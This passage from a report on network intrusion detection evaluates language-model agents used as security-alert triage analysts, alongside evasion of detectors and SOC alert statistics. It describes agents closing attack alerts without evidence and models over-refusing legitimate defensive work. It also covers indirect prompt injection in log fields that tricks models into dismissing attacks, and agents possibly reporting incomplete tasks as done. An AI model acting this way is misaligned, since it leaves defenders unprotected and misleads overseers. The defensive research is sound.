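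The attacks in this test were also fixed. Alatawi calculated the alterations against an undefended network and never recalculated them against the defended detectors. An informed attacker would have done so. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2024 survey by Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, found that research on network detectors had only partly addressed such adaptive attacks, and it recommends testing every defence against them. Without that test here, the 3% is a success rate only for attackers who don't know about the defence.

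It's hard to tell from these figures how much accuracy was lost by training with altered attacks. This training changed the task from two classes to three (normal, attack and altered attack), so the balanced accuracies in the table aren't strictly comparable. Confusing an ordinary attack with an altered one lowers the score, although either label would alert an analyst. A score of 0.98 averaged over three classes could also mean a false alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 6%. A buyer would need the false alarm rate on harmless traffic before and after this training. elShehaby and Matrawy warn that adversarial training greatly increases training time and often reduces accuracy, but they don't measure either effect.

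### Making evasion more expensive

Other defences try to limit what an intruder can change. elShehaby and Matrawy propose a method that scores each feature by how easily an outsider could alter it, then drops or masks the easiest ones. The remaining features might include the target's replies, which the intruder doesn't send but can still influence in some ways. For example, copying the payroll files in small portions makes the server's replies smaller. The defender also loses the information in the discarded features, so the method needs testing on unaltered attacks as well as altered ones.

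Traffic normalisation addresses the problem that Ptacek and Newsham found. A device between the internet and the company's computers rewrites or removes ambiguous packets so that the detector and the target interpret the traffic in the same way. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich described a design in 2001. Because every packet passes through the normaliser, it can slow traffic or break unusual but harmless connections, and if it fails it may cut off the network. Normalisation also does not help against a thief whose traffic is well formed.

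A decoy, such as a file or an account that no employee has any reason to use, is useful against that thief. The company raises an alert if anyone touches it. Imitating the clerk doesn't protect a thief who opens the decoy, because the clerk never opens it. Suppose that intruders' actions make up 2 in 100,000 events at a site, as in Axelsson's example, and that 20% of those actions touch a decoy, compared with one in a million harmless events. An alert then multiplies the odds that an event is an intruder's by 200,000, and about 80% of alerts are correct.

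Those rates are invented, and neither Alatawi nor Raj and colleagues tested decoys or normalisation. In the calculation, 80% of the intruders' actions still raise no alert. An intruder who knows which files he wants may never touch the decoy. One who learns where it is can avoid it, so the company has to keep its location secret and move it from time to time.

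## Tests of language models as security analysts

The detectors described so far only raise alerts. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can then be used to work out what an alert means. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text and connect it to tools such as a log search.

Suppose an AI agent built on such a model receives the alert about the payroll clerk's login at 2:40. It might search the SIEM for the clerk's earlier night logins, then check which files the account opened. It then writes a verdict with its reasons and either closes the alert or escalates it to a human analyst. It can also lock the account if the SOC has given it access to response tools. Two agents with access to the same logs may disagree because they searched for different things. Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, since nobody may look at it again.

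### Questions about known attacks

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), which Microsoft researchers helped build, is one of the first benchmarks to test how well language model agents investigate attacks by searching security logs. The team simulated eight attacks, each modelled on a real one, against a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud, and collected 57 tables of logs. For each of the 589 test questions, the agent gets one alert and must find an answer elsewhere in the logs, such as the identifier of an account the attacker used later. To do this, it has to work out how the tables are organised, write database queries and follow the links from one record to the next.

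A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer earns partial credit for each intermediate finding it contains, 0.4 for the last one before the answer, 0.4² for the one before that, and so on. A wrong answer can therefore score almost 0.67, because

0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 2/3

In the 2026 conference version, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.293. Progress has been fast, and newer models have come out since. Because the scoring gives partial credit, the best model could have answered considerably fewer than 61% of the questions correctly.

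Some of the higher scores for older models depend on help that a SOC couldn't give. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could try each question up to three times, but the test program flagged each failed attempt. Scores also depend on alerts from other detectors. In a separate test, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, and rose to 0.459 when they kept only the alerts. The rise is partly due to the test's design, because they had generated the questions from the alerts.

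*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests how well language models interpret evidence that someone has already collected. It has 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malware running in a sealed test computer and 588 about published reports on attackers. A question can have several correct options, and a model scores only if it selects all of them and no others. The models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the report questions correctly, compared with about 0.6% and 1.7% for random guessing.

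This scoring is strict, because a model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The scores are from 2025 and exclude GPT-5 and Claude 4, which came out after the work was finished. Deason and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a forecast of accuracy in a real SOC, and recommend that organisations build tests from their own data.

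In both benchmarks, the question can reveal that there was an attack. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, which presents SIABENCH, a benchmark from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. They took 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts and rewrote the questions. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from where, instead of asking which address scanned the network. They also renamed files and paraphrased descriptions, because models might have memorised the published solutions. Of the 11 models they tested, recent ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than their predecessors, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

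No security vendor helped write SIABENCH, whereas Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell products for the work their benchmarks measure. However, the modest scores in those two benchmarks do little to promote the products. Small samples are a more obvious problem in this field. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a triage agent with perfect scores on six invented alerts. Apparently only four of the six were attacks, judging by the figures for the simpler program it was compared with. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

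### Deciding whether an alert is real

A triage agent must decide whether there was an attack. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* by replaying four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM. They selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records and chose whether to close or escalate the alert.

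The test compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest searched up to three times and then decided. Others searched for longer, took a majority vote of three investigations, or reviewed their own conclusions. The simplest did best, but it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst closed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

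Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

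The improvement is large, but the debate between agents doesn't seem to explain much of it. Tsegai and colleagues also tested versions with fewer agents on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts in this table were calculated from their published rates. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Version | Attacks caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
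|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

AIDA's investigator agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The other two agents removed four false alarms but increased the amount of text more than fivefold. Most of the gain over the five earlier methods therefore probably came from the investigator's instructions, under which a search that returns nothing leaves the question open. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

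The choice of alerts also limits what the result can show. Two detection rules, both about web requests that a server had rejected, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The agents hadn't seen the labels, so they could not have learned this shortcut from them. But the test barely measures how well they can separate harmless and malicious alerts of the same type, which is harder. For example, all 433 alerts about successful logins to a mail server were harmless.

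AIDA also did well on a second recording, catching 19 of 20 attacks with two false alarms. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%. On the main sample, AIDA raised 12 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 1.2%. At that rate, precision would fall from 95% to about 8% in a SOC where one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, instead of almost one in five as in that sample.

### Verdicts that the logs do not support

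A search may find nothing because nothing happened or because the agent searched for the wrong thing. The five earlier methods often treated an empty result as evidence that there was no attack. One of them closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

Across the five methods, Tsegai and colleagues counted 1,148 alerts that an agent closed without retrieving any records. Of these, 211 (18.4%) were attacks, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing alerts at random would have worked about as well. Most of the verdicts were still correct because most alerts were harmless, and the written justifications could have sounded sensible. An analyst who spot-checked a few dozen might easily conclude that the agent was reliable.

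Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first method, the model made most of these changes without any new evidence, by reinterpreting what it had already read.

Stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether an alert is a real attack. In one example from the AIDA tests, the investigator saw seven successful logins to one mail account in three minutes and declared an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The challenger replied that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the judge closed the alert. The judge was right, but decided partly on the grounds that there had been no failed logins and no connections from outside. A thief who had the account's password and was already using a computer inside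 the company would leave the same record.

Verdicts also changed with the method the agent used to organise its work, even though the model and the logs stayed the same. All five methods caught 32 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed 26. The other 167, or 74%, were caught by at least one method and missed by at least one other. Tsegai and colleagues ran each method only once per alert, so these figures don't show how often the same method would give a different verdict on a second run. A signature gives the same result every time, but many language models generate text partly at random, and one different search early on can lead to a different verdict. A buyer should therefore ask for repeated runs on the same alerts.

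### What a filter removes

Some SOCs might use a language model only to filter out false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its computers. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also 31–44% of the attacks.

Such a filter would reduce the false alarms in the earlier month of logins from 192 to about 19, and the real alerts from eight to five. Analysts would quickly notice precision rising from 4% to about 20%, but not the three missing intrusions. At $25 per false alarm, the filter would save about $4,300, less than a tenth of what one payroll theft could cost the company.

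Canale got better results by restricting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Under these rules, 80% of the detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of the model's output. In three simulated periods, the outcome of 25 attacks depended on the model, and it missed none. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could have been as high as about 12%. It missed four attacks in three further periods.

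The complete system, including the detectors that feed the model, found 61% of attacks in the first three periods, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. He regards his positive results as best cases, since the simulation records every layer of the company's systems. The restrictions limited the harm the language model could do, but they could not catch attacks that the detectors had missed.

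Extra training can also increase errors. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct verdicts. Before reinforcement learning, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the training run. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced the figure to 13%.

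### A language model against decision trees

A language model can also classify network traffic directly. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, September 2026) compared XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with RoBERTa, a small language model. Atif and Ali turned each connection record into a line of text and trained RoBERTa only to label it harmless or malicious.

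The tests used one dataset from Australia and one from Canada. For the evasion test, the features of each attack were moved part of the way towards the average for harmless traffic. The table gives F1 scores. Half of the records in each test were attacks, so flagging every record would score 0.67.

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Australian network, same in training and test | 0.997 | 0.994 |
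| Trained on the Australian, tested on the Canadian | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Trained on the Canadian, tested on the Australian | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Attacks moved 20% towards harmless traffic | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Attacks moved 50% towards harmless traffic | 0.77 | 0.94 |

RoBERTa and XGBoost performed almost equally well on the network they had trained on. On the Canadian network, both detected 87% of attacks, but RoBERTa flagged 78% of the harmless records and XGBoost flagged 27%. Both false alarm rates would be too high for a SOC. When the detectors were trained on the Canadian network and tested on the first one, both missed at least 96% of the attacks.

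XGBoost's lead on the Canadian network partly comes from how the study was designed. Atif and Ali tried three sets of features and kept the one that gave XGBoost its best score on that network, 0.81, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for the other two. They did not choose the features to suit RoBERTa. A buyer would have no labelled attacks from the new network, and so could not choose features this way.

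RoBERTa was much more resistant to evasion. At the 20% setting, it detected about 94% of the attacks, compared with 45% for XGBoost, and both had false alarm rates below 1%. XGBoost may again have done worse partly because decision trees use fixed thresholds. But Atif and Ali edited the table of features, so their results have the same limits as the earlier experiments of this kind. They also trained RoBERTa only once for each network and didn't tailor the alterations to either detector. RoBERTa processed a few hundred records a second at most, while XGBoost processed around a million. A company could use RoBERTa to recheck suspicious traffic, but couldn't easily run it on all traffic.

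### Refusing defensive work

Unlike a signature-based detector, a language model may refuse to examine a file, because its developers have trained it to refuse requests that could help an attacker. Defenders often have to ask about the same things, such as how a piece of malware survives a restart.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, measured how often language models refuse to help security defenders. It used 2,390 exchanges collected from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. A program searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals and counted 12.2% as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

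| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers sorted requests by keyword and put each one in the first category that matched. Log analysis was last on the list, so a request to find malware in a log counted as malware analysis. The last row is therefore only partly reassuring for triage, because it leaves out some of the log reading that takes up most of a triage agent's time.

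Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a competition (21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't). Students may have said this mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, which could explain the difference. To check, Campbell and colleagues had the same requests rewritten without the statement, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statement itself raised refusals, although rewriting a request can also change its tone. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

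The refusal rates are probably too high. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. One can't reduce all the rates by the same proportion, because the program had flagged a much larger share of those 200 replies than of the whole collection. The models are also two years old, and newer ones may be more or less cautious.

A student can rephrase a question that a model refuses, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent working alone may be unable to, and could report a task as finished when part of it was never done. They didn't measure how often this happens because their data contain only single exchanges with people. Hugging Face found that refusals blocked forensic work after a break-in in 2026.

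### Text planted in the evidence

Some fields in a log contain text that the intruder chose, such as the name typed into a login form. An ordinary detector treats this text as data, but a language model processes it together with its instructions and may follow a command or be misled by a false explanation hidden in the text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) reports tests of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, on invented logs. Planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average, and 11.8% with the strongest of the simple defences tested. As with other kinds of evasion, an average over many attempts is a poor guide to how often an intruder will succeed after finding one that works.

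Canale's simulation produced a similar result. False cover stories in fields that the attacker controlled made the model close more attack alerts, even though its instructions were to trust none of the fields. Once fixed rules limited the model's authority, an attacker who adapted his text failed to hide any of the seven attacks he tried to disguise. With so few attempts, that result is still consistent with a success rate of about 35%. The approach is sensible even so, because the planted text can influence only the decisions that the rules leave to the model.

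These laboratory results don't show how often intruders try this against working security operations centers. A successful attempt would cause its own alert to be closed, so counts of known cases would tend to be too low.

### Analysts with and without AI help

Many companies will give the model to an analyst instead of letting it decide. Benchmarks of the model alone can't show whether that helps, because the analyst might catch the model's mistakes or might accept a wrong verdict they would not have reached alone.

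Deason and colleagues cite a 2024 thesis by Openime Oniagbi, who studied language-model agents for first-line triage in a laboratory with synthetic data. They report that the agents made initial triage significantly faster, reduced analysts' mental effort, and worked best as assistants rather than on their own. Their summary gives no sample size, accuracy figures or funder, so it is weak evidence for buying such a tool. Tsegai and colleagues leave to future work how analysts would use AIDA's records and how often they would overrule it.

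A convincing trial would assign analysts at random to work with or without the model, on alerts whose true cause the researchers know, and measure errors as well as time. It would also have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two miss rates that average p, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

judgements of real attacks. If help from the model cut the miss rate from 40% to 30%, that would be about 364 per group. With 20 attack alerts for each analyst, the trial would need at least 19 analysts in each group, and more in practice, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A vendor that reports only the time saved has measured the easier half. An analyst can save a lot of time by agreeing with everything the model writes.

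### An agent left to act alone

Replayed incidents are useful for comparing agents, but they don't measure the protection a company would get. Every alert in Tsegai and colleagues' test came from a detector, so the test leaves out intrusions that detectors miss. If the detectors catch 80% of intrusions and the agent keeps 97% of those, about 78% of all intrusions reach an analyst. If the agent closes 40% of the detected intrusions, only 48% of all intrusions do.

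A recording also can't react to what the agent does. Suppose the agent locks the clerk's account at 2:45. A real thief would notice and might switch to a second account, delete the logs or start encrypting files. In a replay, he does exactly what he did when the recording was made. Similarly, if the agent wrongly disconnects the payroll system, the recording doesn't show staff going unpaid, so the benchmark doesn't measure that harm. By the earlier calculation for Kott's trade-off, disconnecting that system made sense only if the alert had at least a 44% chance of being real. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent weighs its actions in this way.

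Benchmark evidence is also usually in better condition than evidence in a real investigation. Jajodia and colleagues assume that the files needed for an investigation are intact and accessible. An intruder with an administrator's password may have altered them or switched off the logging. An agent that treats an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong would then close the alert.

Language models also repeat mistakes in a way that an average score doesn't show. A tired analyst may dismiss one strange login but question the next, whereas copies of one agent with the same instructions may dismiss every alert of a certain kind, every night and at every company that bought the product.

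Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions, though supervisors may rely on the agent too heavily. A company that wants to let the agent act without that review could first have it propose actions on the live network without carrying them out, and compare them with what its analysts did. This would show how often the agent proposed disconnecting the wrong machine. To learn how intruders respond when the agent acts, the company would have to hire people to attack a realistic copy of its network while the agent defends it.

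## Measurements and surveys from security operations centres

Tests with hired attackers or replayed incidents show how a defence copes with arranged attacks, but only a count at a working SOC can show how many alerts it receives on an ordinary day and how few of them come from intruders. Few SOCs allow such a count, because their records are sensitive.

### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

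The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, gave researchers access to its network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022. The centre has thousands of machines, more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 115,617,526 alerts over 1,329 days, or about 87,000 a day. All came from Zeek, an open-source program that monitors network traffic.

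The average number of alerts per day fell from about 135,000 before September 2020 to about 25,000 from December 2020 onwards. In the later period, a router handled 45% of alerts by automatically blocking their source, which left about 13,800 a day for people to handle. The full workload was larger, because the data leave out alerts from endpoint detection and response (EDR) and other products.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause.

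| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The researchers identified successful attacks by matching alerts to the addresses and dates in the SOC's own forensic reports. They counted an alert as a failed attempt if the router had blocked its source, unless the cause was harmless. To identify harmless triggers, they worked with two SOC analysts who knew which machines had a good reason to behave oddly. They accepted only clear cases, so the 48.9% figure for harmless triggers is a minimum. The quarter of alerts left unclassified could include more of any kind, even successful attacks that the SOC missed.

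About one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, a precision of 0.008%. If failed attempts also count as intrusions, as they did in Axelsson's calculation, precision rises to at least 27%. A vendor and a customer could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the detector was effective, using the same month of alerts.

The alerts also cluster heavily. One break-in to a database server produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, a second attack produced 12 and a third produced one. Two sources account for about three-quarters of the harmless triggers. Outside firms hired by the centre to test its defences set off 2.7 million, and another 2.6 million were mostly notices that Zeek had failed to write a log. Grouping the alerts would reduce both sets to a few incidents, though a SOC shouldn't ignore the logging failures.

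Even the SOC's own staff didn't always know which activity was harmless. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a staff member had set up to test the router and never documented.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. The analyst added that the team still had to look at them. Of the survey respondents who gave figures, one said that one alert in 100 was a real threat and another said 50 in 200.

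When the interviewers asked what "false positive" meant, some analysts distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers". They called an alert a false alarm if nothing relevant to security had happened. In a benign trigger, the software correctly detects what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it or has decided to accept it. For example, a rule that flags outdated versions of Java is always correct, but it fires constantly because many companies still run them.

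The boundary isn't always clear. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale triggered a rule for detecting database attacks, because "drop table" is also a database command. The rule matched the words it was written to match, and the SOC couldn't switch it off without losing protection against real attacks.

All of these count as false alarms in the earlier table of four outcomes, because the activity was harmless, and all of them lower precision. But reducing them takes different fixes. A more accurate detector would still flag the old Java, so the company has to update Java or record an exception, whereas the vendor can fix a badly written rule.

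The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may also explain a disagreement between studies. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed SOC managers and analysts, who did not consider false positives a major problem. But in the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners said that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Both groups could be describing the same alerts if the first did not count benign triggers as false positives.

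Some causes lie outside the software. One team spent a lot of effort on a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about, although the network staff sat next to them. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks for a fee described pressure to pass on every doubtful alarm, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior contacts, and five of the seven SOCs were in Britain, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

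### Attacks that raised no useful alert

A SOC cannot count the intrusions it never noticed, so Yang and colleagues examined how the centre had discovered each of the 11 successful attacks it knew of from the period. Zeek's alerts had revealed seven, account owners had reported two, and other people or tools had found the remaining two.

Zeek revealed seven of the 11 known attacks, or 64%, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 89%. Any undiscovered attacks would lower the figure. With five, for instance, Zeek would have revealed seven of 16, or 44%.

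Zeek revealed seven of the eleven attacks. The four it missed were all among the seven that began with a compromised user account. These numbers are small, but they fit the example of the payroll clerk's stolen password. Zeek mostly caught intruders when they did something noisy afterwards, such as scanning other machines, and missed them when they took a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails.

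In the database break-in, the intruder got in at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, through an account with no password, and Zeek raised no alert. Two minutes later, the server began scanning other machines and the alerts started. An analyst noticed at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after the break-in, and cut the server off. In the longer record of attacks since 2002, more began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

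Missed intrusions can at least lead to better rules. After an intruder mined cryptocurrency on the centre's computers without setting off Zeek, the SOC wrote new rules to detect mining. When an internal user later mined Bitcoin, Zeek raised an alert, one of 24,921 that day.

### How long intruders stay

Another indirect measure of misses is dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for customers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The report also breaks down intrusions by who discovered them.

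| Who revealed the intrusion | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organisation | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% in 2024. According to a press report reposted on longform.social, the median time to discovery was nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider did.

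An attacker who demands a ransom ends the dwell time by announcing the attack. The median dwell time can therefore fall because more intruders reveal themselves, even if detectors haven't improved. This may explain part of the long decline from the 146 days that the news aggregator Fixed Intel gives for 2015.

A rise in median dwell time doesn't necessarily mean that detection got worse. Mandiant links the latest rise to the number of cases involving espionage or North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Both groups had a median of 122 days. The data include only intruders who are found, so a company that finds one after a year adds a long stay that would otherwise have gone uncounted.

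The Illinois centre discovered 66% of attacks on the day they began, so its median detection time was less than a day. This figure goes back to 2002 and covers at most 123 of the centre's 227 known attacks, because the other reports lack a start time. The difference from Mandiant's 14 days probably comes mainly from the choice of cases. The centre recorded every successful attack it knew of, including noisy ones that its own staff stopped within hours. A company that stops an intruder that quickly has little reason to hire Mandiant.

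Mandiant's data therefore leave out many quick discoveries, which makes detection look slower than it is. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, which makes it look faster. Nobody knows what proportion of intrusions go undiscovered, but if there were one for every two in the data, the median for all intrusions would be the time by which victims had discovered three-quarters of the known cases, which is longer than 14 days.

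Mandiant also has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells investigations and simulated attacks, and the report advises companies to hunt for hidden intruders and test themselves with simulated attacks. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check which cases they include.

### Switched-off detectors and unwatched machines

Some of the long stays occur because intruders hide their activity. Mandiant reports that they wipe logs, alter the dates on files and disable security controls, which can make it almost impossible to reconstruct what they took. Counts of such cases are probably too low, since intruders who destroy records may also destroy the evidence that they did so. Mandiant advises companies to copy logs to a central store immediately and to raise an alert when a machine's logs stop unexpectedly.

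Intruders often don't need to disable EDR because the systems they attack don't have it. EDR usually can't run on routers, on the gateways through which staff connect from home, or on hypervisors, the programs that let one computer run many virtual machines. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, describes espionage groups that deliberately target such network devices. Intrusions using the Brickstorm malware lasted 393 days on average.

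Many companies keep logs for only 90 days. If they discover such an intruder on day 393, their oldest logs date from about day 303, so the evidence of how the intruder got in is long gone. Records also disappear without intruders deleting them. The incident reports for two of the 11 attacks in Illinois mentioned Zeek alerts that Yang and colleagues could no longer find.

### Alert fatigue and the effect of rarity

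Axelsson predicted that analysts would stop trusting a detector if most of its alarms were false. Security staff now call this alert fatigue. People who handle too many alerts, most of them pointless, become slower and less careful. In a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff cited by Yang and colleagues, 51% felt their team was overwhelmed. Such surveys show that people feel overloaded, but not how many attacks they miss as a result.

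Direct measurements of analysts' judgement are rarer. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) collected 13,798 decisions from four analysts at one SOC. Three of them reviewed the same queue of 2,000 alerts, and they escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of it. On a queue that no software had ranked, the study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

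κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was −0.02, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By chance alone, two people who escalated 62% and 17% of alerts would agree on about 42% of them. The study can't establish whether fatigue was the cause, and it presents its human results as preliminary. The tentative evidence that sorting by software helps analysts comes from 22 escalations by one person. But if colleagues disagree this much, an analyst's review is weak evidence that the verdict was right.

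Analysts do better in a study by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They showed 12 employees of a SOC real alarms from their own workplace, and 83% of the verdicts were correct, but correct explanations were rare. Human analysts evidently share a weakness with the language models that closed alerts without any supporting records. An accuracy of 83% is also a poor predictor of performance on a queue where almost every alert is harmless.

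Rarity itself may make attacks harder to notice, even for someone who isn't tired. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested it with a simulated office job, in which each participant dealt with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, which is 3, 15 or 60 emails. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate p:

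accuracy ≈ a + b × log p

where a and b are constants and b is positive. Under this formula, each fivefold drop in the attack rate costs about the same amount of accuracy.

The sample was only 33 people, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by a security company. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% group faced only 33 attacks in total. The successful attacks in Illinois made up a share of alerts about 130 times smaller than 1%. Extending the formula that far would be a mistake, because at low enough shares it predicts an accuracy below zero.

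Sawyer and Hancock described a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automation stops more attacks, people become worse at catching the rest. Automation can still reduce the total number of attacks that get through. Suppose a person catches 80 of 100 attacks without a filter. If a filter stops 90 of them first, the person might catch only 60% of the remaining ten, but four attacks would get through instead of 20.

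The effect also helps the analyst if the software removes false alarms without closing real alerts. Attacks then make up a larger share of what the analyst sees, so they should be easier to notice.

### Analysts with AI assistants

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it properly. An analyst may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook an attack because the software didn't flag it. The usual complaint about older detectors was that they produced too many alerts. An assistant that writes a fluent explanation for closing an alert creates a different problem, because the explanation is easy to accept.

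*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in a wide range of SOC roles. As the interviewees hand more work to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks they will miss by relying on the model. Interviews can establish that experienced staff expect this problem, but not how often it happens.

In studies of actual use, analysts have started using AI fairly cautiously. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts in a SOC, built an AI agent to assist the staff and observed how they used it. Analysts could choose whether to use the agent, and they made the final decisions. The paper also cites an earlier study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. Those analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical records and improving their writing, and made the decisions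 themselves.

That works out to about seven queries per analyst per month. Analysts who consult a model this rarely, and choose when to do so, have time to check its answers. Their behaviour is a poor guide to how analysts act when a model classifies every alert and they have to approve hundreds of classifications in a shift.

### What a person in the loop can check

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, and 18 agreed that detection needs a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decisions. The practitioners know the work, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical. Whether a person is an effective safeguard depends on how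 many decisions there are and how much time the person has for each.

At the Illinois centre, 13,764 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. If all nine members of the SOC worked 40 hours a week and did nothing but triage, the time for each alert would be

9 × 40 × 3,600 / (7 × 13,764) ≈ 13 seconds

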